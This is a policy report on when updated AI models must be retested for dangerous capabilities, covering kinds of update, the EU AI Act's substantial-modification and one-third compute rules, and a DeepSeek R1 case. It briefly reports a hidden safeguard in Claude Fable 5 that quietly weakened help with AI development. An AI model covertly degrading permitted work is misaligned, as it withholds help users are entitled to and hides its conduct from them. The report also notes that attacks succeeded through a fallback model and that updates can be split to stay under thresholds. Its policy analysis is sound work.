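# When an updated AI model must be tested again for dangerous capabilities

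## What an update is and what a retesting rule must decide

Companies that develop the most capable AI models test them for dangerous capabilities before release. Testers check whether a model could seriously help someone build a biological weapon or mount a cyberattack, or could cause harm on that scale by itself. Laws in the European Union and some US states now build on this practice, as do the companies' own safety policies. But developers keep changing a model after testing it, and repeating every test after every change would be far too expensive. Each law or policy therefore needs a retesting rule, which specifies which changes require new tests. The condition in such a rule is called its trigger.

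A language model consists of its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers set most of them in pre-training, a large first run on a vast amount of text, and refine them in post-training, which is all later training. They save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at different points in training. Customers use a checkpoint in a particular configuration, which includes standing instructions, tools, a limit on how long the model may work, and filters that block certain requests. A test result applies to one checkpoint in one configuration. Once either changes, the result is evidence about a system similar to the product, not the product itself.

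Even on release day, the tested model may differ from the released one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the company's test report on that model, describes biological and chemical weapons tests that involved people. In most of them, the participants used an earlier checkpoint without the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests, because refusals would have hidden what it could do. Anthropic calls that checkpoint representative, and it probably was. (The summary of the findings states that all the evaluations used the final checkpoint, which is hard to reconcile with the detailed account.) Still, someone had to judge that evidence from one checkpoint held for another, and every retesting rule depends on such judgments.

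### What an assessment involves

A full assessment is the complete set of dangerous capability tests, run with strong elicitation and followed by a written judgment. Elicitation means getting the model to perform at its best by removing refusals, supplying tools and writing expert prompts.

For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had specialists in biology and chemical defence try to plan catastrophic attacks with the model's help and score that help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median score was 2. Two chemists rated the model about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. In a separate exercise, five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to devise a defence against an engineered crop disease. In automated tests, the model scored 0.81 and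 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers any score above 0.80 notable. It also scored 0.58 on virology questions with images, while human experts averaged 0.221.

From this evidence, Anthropic concluded that it should treat the model as able to help people with basic technical training make known weapons, but not as able to replace the rare specialists needed to make a novel one. Anthropic reached this conclusion by judgment rather than by formula, because it had to weigh one chemist's score of 0 against two much higher scores for the same model.

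The automated tests are the cheap part. Panels of weapons specialists are not, and so developers use a screening test, a cheap and usually automated check, to decide whether a full assessment is worth running. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has this structure. Every model that it covers goes through "Scalable Evaluations", automated tests with warning levels that OpenAI fixes in advance. If the results leave doubt, an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, can ask for "Deep Dives", such as red-teaming by human experts or laboratory studies by outsiders. (This is version 2 of the framework, which OpenAI is now rewriting, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August.)

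Developers also skip expensive tests when they think they already know the result. Anthropic may leave out uplift trials, which measure how much a model improves people's performance, for models that do not advance the frontier. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model released in October 2026, had only automated tests for biological and chemical weapons. The company argued that Claude Sonnet 5.5 had not reached the higher risk thresholds because it was weaker on most tests than the larger Claude Opus 5.5, which had not reached them either.

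This is a sensible way to save effort, but a model that is "weaker on most tests" can still be stronger on some. Haiku 5.5 beat both Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 at predicting the properties of RNA sequences. Anthropic adds that Haiku struggled to turn those predictions into new designs, which is a good reason not to worry much about this case, but the company could only learn that by running the test.

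### Kinds of update

An update can change the weights, the software around them, or the circle of people who can use them.

- Further pre-training continues the first large run on new data, for instance another year of web pages.
- Fine-tuning trains the model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as a few thousand solved chemistry problems.
- Reinforcement learning has the model attempt tasks, scores the attempts and strengthens whatever earned a high score. A developer might use it to get a coding model through longer jobs.
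- Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, usually to give a small, cheap model much of a large one's skill.
- A new harness changes the software that gives a model its tools, memory and repeated attempts. Connecting a chat model to a web browser and a command line is an update of this kind.
- More inference compute means more computing power at the moment of use, so that the same weights can work on a problem for an hour, say, where they used to have a minute.
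- Changed safeguards alter what the product blocks or refuses. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a hidden safeguard that weakened its help with building frontier AI models. According to thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a backlash led the company to undo this within 48 hours, and the product now visibly hands such requests to an older model. Anthropic revised the published system card to match.
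- Wider access puts an unchanged model in more hands. OpenAI moves its models from sealed-off research use to its own staff and then to the public, and requires a safety review before each move, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

A rule that counts only training as an update will miss half of this list, since a new harness, more inference compute, changed safeguards and wider access all leave the weights unchanged. Better prompts, harnesses and tools can substantially raise a model's capabilities, as METR, which evaluates frontier models, explains in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), its comparison of twelve company policies. OpenAI therefore treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may be able to do. A model's capabilities can exceed those found in its assessment even if its developer does nothing, because outsiders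 can write a better harness for it. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone with the hardware can also fine-tune them.

### Four choices in every rule

A retesting rule must specify what to measure, which earlier model to compare with (the baseline model), how large a difference counts, and what the developer must do when a difference is that large.

The measure can be an input, such as training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The EU's one-third rule for modified models works this way. The measure can also be calendar time, a test score, or both, as in Anthropic's former rule with its fourfold and six-month triggers. Or it can be a person's considered judgment. Compute is convenient because a developer can count it before training starts, but the count doesn't capture the effect of a new harness. Test scores are closer to what matters, but they often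 measure it indirectly. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* records that Magic, a company that builds coding models, promised to put a full system of dangerous capability tests in place once its models passed 50% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. Magic's rule used a programming score as a proxy for dangers that potentially include biological weapons.

The choice of baseline can determine whether a rule ever requires a new test. Suppose a rule requires new tests after a 10% gain, and a developer ships a series of updates that each add 8%. If each update is compared with the version just before it, none ever reaches 10%. If each is compared with the last model that had a full assessment, the second update passes the threshold, because 1.08 × 1.08 is about 1.17. Some companies use another organisation's model as a baseline. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, presumes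 its model to be below a danger threshold if it scores lower on relevant benchmarks than another organisation's model that evaluators have already found to be below it. The reliability of that presumption depends on the quality of the other organisation's tests.

Rules define how large a change must be to require retesting with either a number or an adjective such as "significant". Tests are noisy, so a number can cause false alarms, though it seems stricter. When Anthropic updated the software for its virology questions with images, the score of Claude Mythos 5 rose from 0.56 to 0.59 and that of Claude Opus 5 fell from 0.59 to 0.55, which reversed their order. Anthropic does not consider the shifts meaningful, and that seems right. But a rule triggered by a three-point gain would have required retesting Mythos 5, even though only the test had changed. An adjective avoids such false alarms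 by leaving the decision to a person, who under most company policies works for the developer.

A retesting rule must also specify what happens after an update triggers it, and the rules differ on this more than their similar wording suggests. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets its legal duties, the release of an updated model may lead to "lighter-touch" evaluations. These are screening tests that help OpenAI decide whether it needs more safeguards or a revised risk report. OpenAI conducts a full assessment only if it has reason to think that its case for calling the risks acceptable no longer holds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to publish an analysis of a model's risks when it publicly releases a significantly more capable model, but the clause does not specify which tests must support that analysis.

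Screening can also be circular. OpenAI applies its *Preparedness Framework* to incremental updates that bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". Someone has to notice the increase before the framework applies, but the framework is what prescribes the measuring. OpenAI presumably runs some benchmarks on every update, though the text of the rule does not require it to.

### New model, responsible company, new tests

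People arguing about updates often conflate three questions: whether the changed model is a new model, who is responsible for it, and whether anyone must test it again. Any combination of answers to these questions is possible.

Sonnet 5.5 is a new model in the ordinary sense, but Anthropic relied largely on Opus 5.5 to determine where Sonnet 5.5 stood on the higher thresholds. Conversely, a developer that lets customers fine-tune an existing model has not released a new one, but OpenAI lists this among the changes that can make its earlier reports inapplicable.

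EU law places duties on the provider, meaning whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. OpenAI names OpenAI Ireland Limited as the provider of its most capable models in the EU, while a different company, OpenAI OpCo LLC, is responsible for complying with California's law. The same weights can therefore have two responsible companies at once. If a software firm fine-tunes someone else's published model for use in hospitals, lawyers call the firm a downstream modifier and can ask whether it has taken over some of the original provider's duties. The answer may settle who has to pay for any tests, but it does not show whether the fine-tuning made the model more dangerous.

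Products with different names can run the same model. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 to the general public and Claude Mythos 5.1 to vetted individuals and organisations. Anthropic reports that they are two configurations of one model with identical weights. Fable 5.1 has additional safeguards that block certain work in biology and cybersecurity. The same weights also run in a third product, Claude Security, which scans code for vulnerabilities. Version numbers are also an unreliable guide to how much a model has changed. Anthropic describes the 5.1 model as a new large language model and put it through the expert panels and the other tests, although the step from 5 to 5.1 suggests a minor revision.

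Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 have the same weights, so one set of capability tests can cover both. Anthropic ran its assessment of catastrophic risks on Mythos 5.1, which lacks the extra safeguards that could mask capabilities in Fable 5.1, and applied the results to both models. In June, it had likewise inferred from tests of Mythos 5 that Fable 5 would be similarly well behaved. This inference works for what the weights can do, but the safeguards need separate tests because they are the one thing the two products do not share.

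Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 do score differently on ordinary benchmarks. In Anthropic's own results, Fable 5.1 is 5.1 points behind on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. The software blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, attributes the gap to cyber safeguards that interrupt tasks with no cyberattack in them. If Anthropic loosened those filters, Fable 5.1 would score higher without any training. A rule based on the product's scores would then count it as a more capable model, but a rule based on training compute would not detect the change. The filters can also pass a blocked request to a fallback model, and paddo notes that every successful attack in Anthropic's tests ran on that fallback. Anyone who wants to know what a user can extract from Fable 5.1 therefore has to test two sets of weights, and test again if Anthropic changes the fallback.

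## Substantial modification of AI systems in EU law

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, distinguishes AI models from AI systems. A model is a set of weights, and a system is the finished product built around it, including the interface, filters and any fallback model. The Act's rule on "substantial modification" applies only to systems, chiefly those it classes as high-risk. General-purpose models have a separate rule. California law uses a similar phrase, "substantially modified", but applies it to models.

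High-risk systems fall into two groups. Some are products, or safety components of products, that EU safety law already regulates and that need an outside assessor, such as many medical devices. The others are used for sensitive purposes listed in Annex III of the Act, including recruitment, education and law enforcement. Providers must meet requirements on risk management, data, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, and show this through a conformity assessment. A substantially modified system must be assessed again, although the assessment does not have to cover dangerous capabilities such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

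*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026. It postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. It kept the definition of substantial modification but changed some of the duties that such a modification triggers.

### The definition clause by clause

Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change to an AI system after it has gone on the market or into service. The provider must not have foreseen or planned the change in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the intended purpose for which the provider assessed it. (The glossary in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 96* gives the exact wording.)

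A change to an AI system can count as a substantial modification only if it is made after the system is placed on the market, but it is not always clear when development ends. Companies often try out a new version on a random share of their existing customers. In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the Brussels think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), Schnurr (2026) notes that such a trial could be treated either as research on the next version, which would not be a substantial modification, or as deployment of a modified system, which could be.

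The baseline for whether a change was "not foreseen" is the initial assessment, which the provider writes. If the provider describes many future changes there, fewer later changes will count as substantial modifications, and Schnurr calls the breadth of that description a strategic choice. Because the baseline stays fixed, comparing each new version against it should in principle catch a series of small updates. But the definition refers to "a change" in the singular, so a provider could argue that each of twenty small updates is harmless by itself.

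The **affects compliance** wording sets no minimum size for a change. *Recital 128*, part of the AI Act's explanatory preamble, is broader still, since it covers any change that "may affect" compliance and gives a new operating system as an example. The Commission's *Blue Guide*, its non-binding handbook on EU product rules, is narrower. As Schnurr summarises it, a modification is substantial if it takes the product outside its original risk assessment, creates a new hazard or raises the level of risk, and calls for new protective measures. An update that makes a system more accurate for everyone is probably maintenance under the *Blue Guide*, but a literal reading of the recital could require a new assessment.

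A modification can be substantial because it alters the system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A provider could therefore change the intended purpose by revising its sales material, without changing any code. Schnurr thinks a move from one Annex III use to another is presumably substantial. He finds it harder to judge an expansion within one use, such as when a company that screened applicants for entry-level shop jobs starts screening for all its vacancies.

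Neither alternative mentions capability. If a new model made a hiring tool far better at finding software vulnerabilities, the tool's purpose would still be to rank applicants, and its compliance might well stay the same. The rule would then require nothing, although this is the kind of change that dangerous capability tests are meant to detect.

### Who must reassess

After a substantial modification, the law treats the system as new, and Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment. Under the *Blue Guide*, the provider need not repeat tests on aspects that the change did not affect. Among Annex III systems, the European Union's amending regulation currently provides for outside assessors only in biometrics, so the vendor of a recruitment tool decides whether its own update is substantial and, if so, carries out the new assessment itself.

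Responsibility can also move to another company. Under Article 25(1), as datalawgy, in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, summarises it, a third party can take on the provider's duties in three ways:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system.
- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system.
- It changes the intended purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk.

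Schnurr illustrates substantial modification with a retailer that buys a tool for ranking job applicants and reconfigures it to judge its own employees for promotion. The retailer feeds in attendance records and performance reviews, then adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. Unless the vendor anticipated all these changes in its initial assessment, the retailer has probably become the provider of a new high-risk system.

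An AI system's purpose can change without any technical modification. A company that licenses a general-purpose chat product and builds a CV filter on it becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if the chat product itself is unchanged. Schnurr considers it unclear whether the same applies if the company gives the product to all its staff as an assistant and people in the hiring department start using it to summarise CVs and compare candidates. The chat product never had a conformity assessment, so there is no assessed purpose to measure the change against.

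Once responsibility has moved to a new provider, the original provider no longer counts as the provider of that system, but it must help the new one. The July 2026 amendment made this duty more concrete by requiring the original provider, where relevant, to supply sufficient technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted technical access for testing and validation. The duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. This exception would presumably not help the vendor of a recruitment tool, because such a tool is high-risk from the start.

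### Systems already on the market

A different test applies to high-risk systems that were on the market before the new requirements take effect. Under Article 111(2), the Act covers them only if their designs later undergo "significant changes". The cut-off was originally fixed at 2 August 2026 but now follows the requirements' postponed dates. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111* shows the old and amended texts side by side. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their designs don't change.

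The exemption covers a type of product, not only the copies already sold. A vendor that sells its first recruitment tool in November 2027 can keep selling new copies to private employers for years without a conformity assessment, as long as the design stays the same. Few AI products stay the same for that long, so the vendor would have good reason to call each update minor.

An original recital of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon reproduces, treats "significant change" as equivalent in substance to substantial modification. But a substantial modification is a change that the provider did not foresee in its initial conformity assessment, so the definition is hard to apply to older products, which often have no such assessment. The recital also mentions changes of intended purpose, whereas Article 111(2) mentions only changes in design. It is therefore unclear whether the Act applies to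 an old tool when its vendor starts marketing it for promotion decisions without altering the software.

### Changes planned in advance

Some systems keep learning from their users after sale, and reassessing them after every adjustment would be impractical. Article 43(4) therefore exempts changes to such a system and its performance if the provider determined them in advance, assessed them in the initial conformity assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. The recital describes this learning as automatic adaptation. For other updates, such as a new version that engineers install by hand, the provider has to rely on the words "foreseen or planned" in the general definition, and the Act does not specify how detailed the plan must be.

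The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more explicit arrangement for medical devices that use AI, called the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits the plan when it seeks permission to sell the device. The plan must describe the intended modifications, assess their benefits and risks, and set out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, including the data, the retraining method and the performance that the new version must reach. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

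Both systems let a company settle whether a change will require a new assessment before making it, which seems right for software that changes every few weeks. But the FDA reviews the company's plan in advance, while the vendor of a recruitment tool in the EU can write and approve its own plan, then later decide that an update falls within it.

Even a careful plan covers only the product it describes. Schnurr imagines a hospital where one AI system scores each patient's risk before surgery. A second system uses that score to advise on anaesthetic doses, and a third uses it to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The provider of the first system recalibrates it on newer patients, as its plan allows, and it becomes more accurate for the elderly. But the other two systems were validated on the old scores. If a patient's score drops from high to low risk, the ward system will apply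 looser alarm thresholds, although nobody has changed that system and no single product has undergone a substantial modification.

### A recruitment system with a new model

Schnurr also considers a simpler update to the retailer's original tool for ranking job applicants. The vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside it with a newer version, and the accuracy of its predictions changes significantly.

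Whether the vendor foresaw the swap depends on what it documented. If the initial assessment covers one named model and makes no provision for a successor, the swap is unforeseen. Accuracy is one of the high-risk requirements, so the modification is probably substantial. The vendor is in a better position if it planned for a successor and set limits in advance, for example on ranking errors and on differences between the shortlisting rates of men and women. A statement such as "we may update the underlying model" should not be enough on its own. The vendor could have committed to tests that any replacement must pass, even though it could not assess a model that did not yet exist. The exemption for systems that keep learning fits this case poorly, because replacing a model is not automatic adaptation.

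The vendor knows when it swaps the model itself, but the retailer may notice only that its shortlists look different. A change that the model's developer makes on its own servers is harder for the vendor to detect, because the vendor's software keeps sending requests to the same place. Article 25(4) requires the vendor and its supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the vendor needs to comply. The July 2026 text expressly includes suppliers of AI models, and its exception for free and open-source components does not extend to general-purpose models. But it does not expressly require notice of every model change, and Schnurr finds that the Act contains little on how companies should tell each other about modifications. A prudent vendor would write such notice into the contract.

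The vendor must reassess the hiring tool because it is the provider and it made the change. If the retailer installed a different model and the vendor had not planned for that, the retailer could become the provider instead. The Act is less clear about a change the model's developer makes remotely, but the vendor still sells the tool under its own name and is the natural party to retest it. Even if the developer ran every available dangerous capability test on the new model, those tests would not show whether it ranks applicants for shop jobs fairly.

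If the tool first went on sale before 2 December 2027, it is exempt unless its design changes significantly after that date. Replacing the model after that date is very plausibly such a change, since the recital on substantial modification gives a change of software architecture as an example. The tool would then need its first conformity assessment.

### CERRE's proposals and the missing guidelines

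Schnurr wants the European Commission to give providers usable criteria for these decisions. He suggests asking whether a change adds functions that raise risk, or significantly alters performance, bias or robustness. He also wants the guidance to sort changes by whether they occur in the model, the surrounding software, the safeguards or human oversight. This is perhaps his most useful suggestion, because providers would then consider the effects of a new tool or a weaker filter even if the model's weights stayed the same.

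Schnurr also proposes lists of examples of changes that do and do not count as substantial modifications, like those in EU guidance on medical devices. Another model for such guidance is the draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, under which a company asks whether an update opens new routes of attack or makes a known risk more likely or more serious. The European Commission has published guidance on that law (*Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*). His other recommendations concern general-purpose systems without an assessed baseline, testing before release, notification between companies, and terms that differ from one EU law to another.

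The paper belongs to a series that received support or input from CERRE members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. Those members bear no responsibility for its contents, and Schnurr writes in a personal capacity. Still, companies that release frequent updates would welcome his view that routine updates should normally escape reassessment. He also suggests a periodic check on whether a series of small updates has added up to a substantial modification. That would deal with the twenty harmless updates, but he says only that the Commission "could consider" such a check and weigh it against the cost of compliance.

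Article 96(1)(c) requires the Commission to write guidelines on substantial modification. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 96* sets no deadline for them, though it sets a deadline of 1 August 2027 for guidelines on how the Act fits with other product laws. The Commission promised in *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* to develop the substantial modification guidelines during 2026. The draft guidelines it published on 19 May 2026 cover which systems are high-risk, and they came out after an initial February deadline, as Duball reported in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. No draft or final version of the substantial modification guidelines appears to have been published by December 2026.

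Vendors of recruitment tools have another year before the requirements apply, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on a further extension. If the guidelines are delayed much longer, vendors will have to write their first conformity assessments, including any future changes they want covered, before they know how much detail the Commission expects.

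## When a general-purpose model becomes a new model under EU law

The AI Act has separate rules for providers of general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. All these providers must document their models. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act presumes to carry "systemic risk", must also test them and reduce the dangers they find. How these duties apply to an updated model therefore depends on whether it counts as a new one, but the Act contains almost no guidance on this. One recital mentions that companies can modify or fine-tune general-purpose models into new ones, without specifying when this happens.

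The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) provide the missing rules, one for the company that trained the model and another for anyone else who changes it. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents and access to models, order a provider to reduce risks, and fine it up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

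### Later versions from the original provider

The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with the "large pre-training run". Anything the provider does to the model afterwards, before or after release, is part of the same model's lifecycle. The Commission chose this broad reading because developers distil models, merge their weights and compress them, which makes it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins.

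Version numbers therefore have no legal effect here. If a company pre-trained a model once, sold it, spent a year on reinforcement learning and then sold a far stronger version under a new name, both versions would legally be the same model. The company would still have duties, including a duty to keep assessing systemic risk for as long as the model is in use, but the law would at no point require it to start again as if the model were new.

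The Commission had first proposed a much stricter rule. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Office Clarifies Key Obligations for AI Models* reports that under the draft, a provider's own fine-tuning could have produced a new model if it used more than about 3×10^21 floating-point operations (FLOP, the unit of training compute). That is very little compute for a leading developer, and a serious round of post-training would easily have exceeded it. In the final version, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) summarises it, later development by the original provider never creates a new model, and the compute threshold applies only to other developers.

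It is sometimes unclear whether further training creates a new model. Suppose a provider trains its two-year-old weights on another ten trillion words of text. This could be later development of the old model, or it could be a second large pre-training run and so the start of a new model. The guidelines mention small experimental runs before the large one but do not discuss a second large run. Their wording mostly supports treating the extra training as later development of the old model.

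### The one-third rule for everyone else

Someone who modifies another provider's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Because this is hard to judge, the Commission adds an "indicative criterion" based on compute. Modifiers should expect to count as providers if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

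For many language models, the guidelines approximate training compute with a simple formula:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here P is the number of weights (parameters) and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments that the model reads in training. Fine-tuning usually leaves a model's size unchanged, so P is the same for the original and the modification, and it cancels out when the modification's compute is divided by the original's. In that case, to meet the one-third rule, a modifier has to train the model on at least a third as many tokens as its developer did.

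If the developer trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, a modifier would have to train it on another 5 trillion to reach the threshold. A company that fine-tunes the model on 5,000 solved chemistry problems of 1,000 tokens each uses 5 million tokens, a millionth of the threshold, whether the problems concern fertiliser or nerve agents.

The cancellation also explains why the Commission chose a fraction over a fixed amount of compute. Training a large model takes more compute than training a small one on the same examples, so under a fixed threshold the same fine-tuning project would count as significant only on the large model.

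For a model without systemic risk, the modifier counts only the compute that directly contributes to updating the weights. Where systemic risk is at issue, the count is broader and includes, for example, compute used to generate private training data, even samples that are later discarded. If the modifier distills a "parent" model that others trained, it counts the compute used to generate the parent's outputs but can leave out the compute used to train the parent, even if that was far larger. All these estimates may be off by 30%, so a modifier that arrives at 30% of the original compute could be above or below the threshold.

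It is not always clear who counts as the modifier. Many companies let customers fine-tune a model through an online interface, where the customer supplies the examples but the weights stay on the developer's servers. The Commission would decide such cases individually and suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor. If the developer counts as the modifier, the fine-tuned version is part of the original model's lifecycle and the one-third rule does not apply.

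### Fallback thresholds

Many developers keep their training compute secret. If a modifier cannot be expected to know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the Commission uses a fixed threshold instead. If the original model has systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP, the level above which the Act presumes such risk. Otherwise, it is a third of 10^23 FLOP, the level above which the Commission generally considers a model to be general-purpose if it can produce language, or images or video from text.

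The fixed thresholds can differ greatly from the ones they replace. The table assumes that the two original models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP do not have systemic risk.

| Compute of the original (FLOP) | Threshold if the modifier knows this | Fallback threshold | Known threshold ÷ fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2×10^23 | 6.7×10^22 | 3.3×10^22 | 2 |
| 9×10^24 | 3.0×10^24 | 3.3×10^22 | 90 |
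| 1.2×10^25 | 4.0×10^24 | 3.3×10^24 | 1.2 |
| 5×10^26 | 1.7×10^26 | 3.3×10^24 | 50 |

In the last row, a modifier uses 10^25 FLOP to modify a model trained with 5×10^26 FLOP, adding 2% to its training compute. If the modifier doesn't know the original model's training compute, that amount is well over the fallback threshold, so the modifier becomes a provider with all the duties for systemic risk. If the original developer then discloses the figure, the modifier is far below the threshold based on it and stops being a provider, even though the model hasn't changed.

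Being strict with people who do not know what they are modifying is reasonable, but a fiftyfold difference is hard to defend as caution. It also gives the modifier a strong incentive to find a defensible estimate. This is often possible with open weights, because anyone can count the parameters and needs only a rough idea of the number of tokens. The fallback will probably matter most when a developer publishes its weights but does not disclose information about the training data.

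### DeepSeek R1 as a test case

The Chinese company DeepSeek has published enough about two of its models to illustrate the one-third rule. It released DeepSeek-V3, a general language model, in December 2024. A month later it released DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. DeepSeek made R1 by training V3-Base, the version of V3 that had only been pre-trained.

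DeepSeek's technical report on V3 reports that training took about 2.79 million GPU-hours in total (a GPU-hour is one specialised chip working for one hour). Its paper on R1, published in *Nature* in 2025, gives about 147,000 GPU-hours for the step from V3-Base to R1, or 5.3% of the V3 total. About 101,000 of those hours went into R1-Zero, a preliminary model trained by reinforcement learning alone. The rest went into creating training examples and training R1 itself.

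The training changed the model a great deal. On the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during reinforcement learning. The finished R1 scored 79.8%, about twice the V3 chat model's 39.2%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5% and V3 scored 59.1%. None of these tests measures help with weapons, but someone who had assessed V3 for dangerous capabilities in December would have had little reason to assume that the results still applied to R1 in January.

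An outsider who downloaded V3-Base and trained it the same way would have needed about 930,000 GPU-hours to reach the one-third threshold, more than six times what R1 took. GPU-hours only roughly track FLOP, because the same chip can do more or fewer operations in an hour. Reinforcement learning tends to use chips less efficiently than pre-training, so R1's share measured in FLOP would be below 5%.

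R1 seems to meet the Commission's test, a significant change in capabilities, but it falls far below the indicator, a third of the original model's compute. The guidelines say the indicator is not conclusive, so the Commission could in principle still treat the outsider as a provider. But the Commission's published answers to common questions say that companies become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when a modification uses more than a third of the original's compute. A company that relied on that sentence would have reasonable grounds to complain if the Commission later held it to the vaguer test.

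The fallback threshold gives a different answer again. V3 activates about 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the Commission's formula, which it offers for simpler architectures, gives roughly 3.3×10^24 FLOP. On that basis, the step to R1 took something like 1.7×10^23 FLOP, about five times the fallback threshold for a model without systemic risk. If DeepSeek had published only the weights and outsiders couldn't estimate V3's training compute, the hypothetical modifier would probably have become a provider, with the paperwork that involves.

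In reality DeepSeek made both V3 and R1, so they are one model under the Commission's reading. R1 would have counted as a new model under the draft rule that Wilson Sonsini described, by a margin of about fifty to one.

### Several modifiers in a row

Many groups often modify the same open model in turn. One group improves the model's mathematics and publishes the result, another starts from that version and adds programming, and a third works on long tasks.

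Suppose company A trains a model with 3×10^25 FLOP and publishes the weights. Companies B, C and D then modify it in turn, each adding 9×10^24 FLOP of training to the latest version. Each has used 30% of the original compute, so none passes the threshold of 10^25. Together they have added 2.7×10^25 FLOP, or 90% of what A used. A single company that did all this training would be a provider and would have to assess the model's systemic risk, but under the indicator none of the three companies is a provider.

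The guidelines contain no rule for adding up successive modifications by different actors. They compare the compute used for "the modification", in the singular, with that of "the original model". If company C may count B's version as the original, the original's compute is 3.9×10^25 FLOP and the threshold rises to 1.3×10^25 FLOP. Each modification would then raise the threshold for the next one, making it easier to exempt.

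There is a worse gap at the threshold for systemic risk. Suppose A trains a model with 8×10^24 FLOP, below the threshold of 10^25, and B and C each add 2×10^24. The final version has 1.2×10^25 FLOP of training behind it. The guidelines include the compute behind inherited weights in the assessment of systemic risk, so the Act would presume that the model has high-impact capabilities. But B and C each used only a quarter of the original compute, so neither is a provider under the indicator, and A never trained a model above the threshold. The guidelines do not settle who should notify the Commission and test the model.

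The Commission could fall back on its main test and ask whether C's change was significant. That would help if C's change was large, but not if every change in the chain was modest. The guidelines also don't explain whether a company that publishes four versions in a year has made four modifications or one. The natural answer is one, at least if the company planned them together, but its lawyer may well argue otherwise.

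### What a modifier has to do

A modifier that becomes a provider has lighter duties than the original provider, at least if the model has no systemic risk. It must document its changes. Its copyright policy and public summary of training content need to cover only the data it added. If it is based outside the EU, it must appoint a representative there. Releasing the model as free and open-source can remove the duties on documentation and representation, but not those on copyright and training data.

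None of this involves testing for dangerous capabilities. An outsider who modified V3 using 34% of its original compute would cross the one-third line, but total compute would still be far below the 10^25 FLOP threshold. The outsider would ordinarily only have to produce some additional documents. The one-third rule triggers new safety tests only when the original model has systemic risk or the modification pushes total compute over that threshold.

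The modifier's duties are much heavier if the original model has systemic risk. The Commission presumes that the modified model has high-impact capabilities too. The modifier must notify the Commission within two weeks and include an estimate of the compute and an explanation of the method. It must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. It may argue in its notification that the modified model is exceptional and lacks such capabilities, but it must supply evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides.

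The Commission's published answers describe the duties after a significant modification as documenting the changes and the new training data. This is true for ordinary models, but relying on it for a model with systemic risk would be a bad mistake. For those models, the guidelines impose the full set of risk duties and do not limit the evaluation to what the modifier changed. Such a limit would also make little technical sense, because fine-tuning alters weights that the whole model shares, and new training in programming can affect how the model answers questions about chemistry.

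Lawyers have started to use contracts to address the remaining uncertainty. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) suggests that a developer's licence could restrict the kinds of fine-tuning a customer may do, make the customer cover fines resulting from its breaches, and specify that anyone who releases a modified model under their own name becomes the provider. Such terms can work when two companies negotiate, but they suit open-source models poorly because a developer keeps the Act's open-source exemptions only if its licence lets people freely modify and redistribute the model.

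### Models from before August 2025

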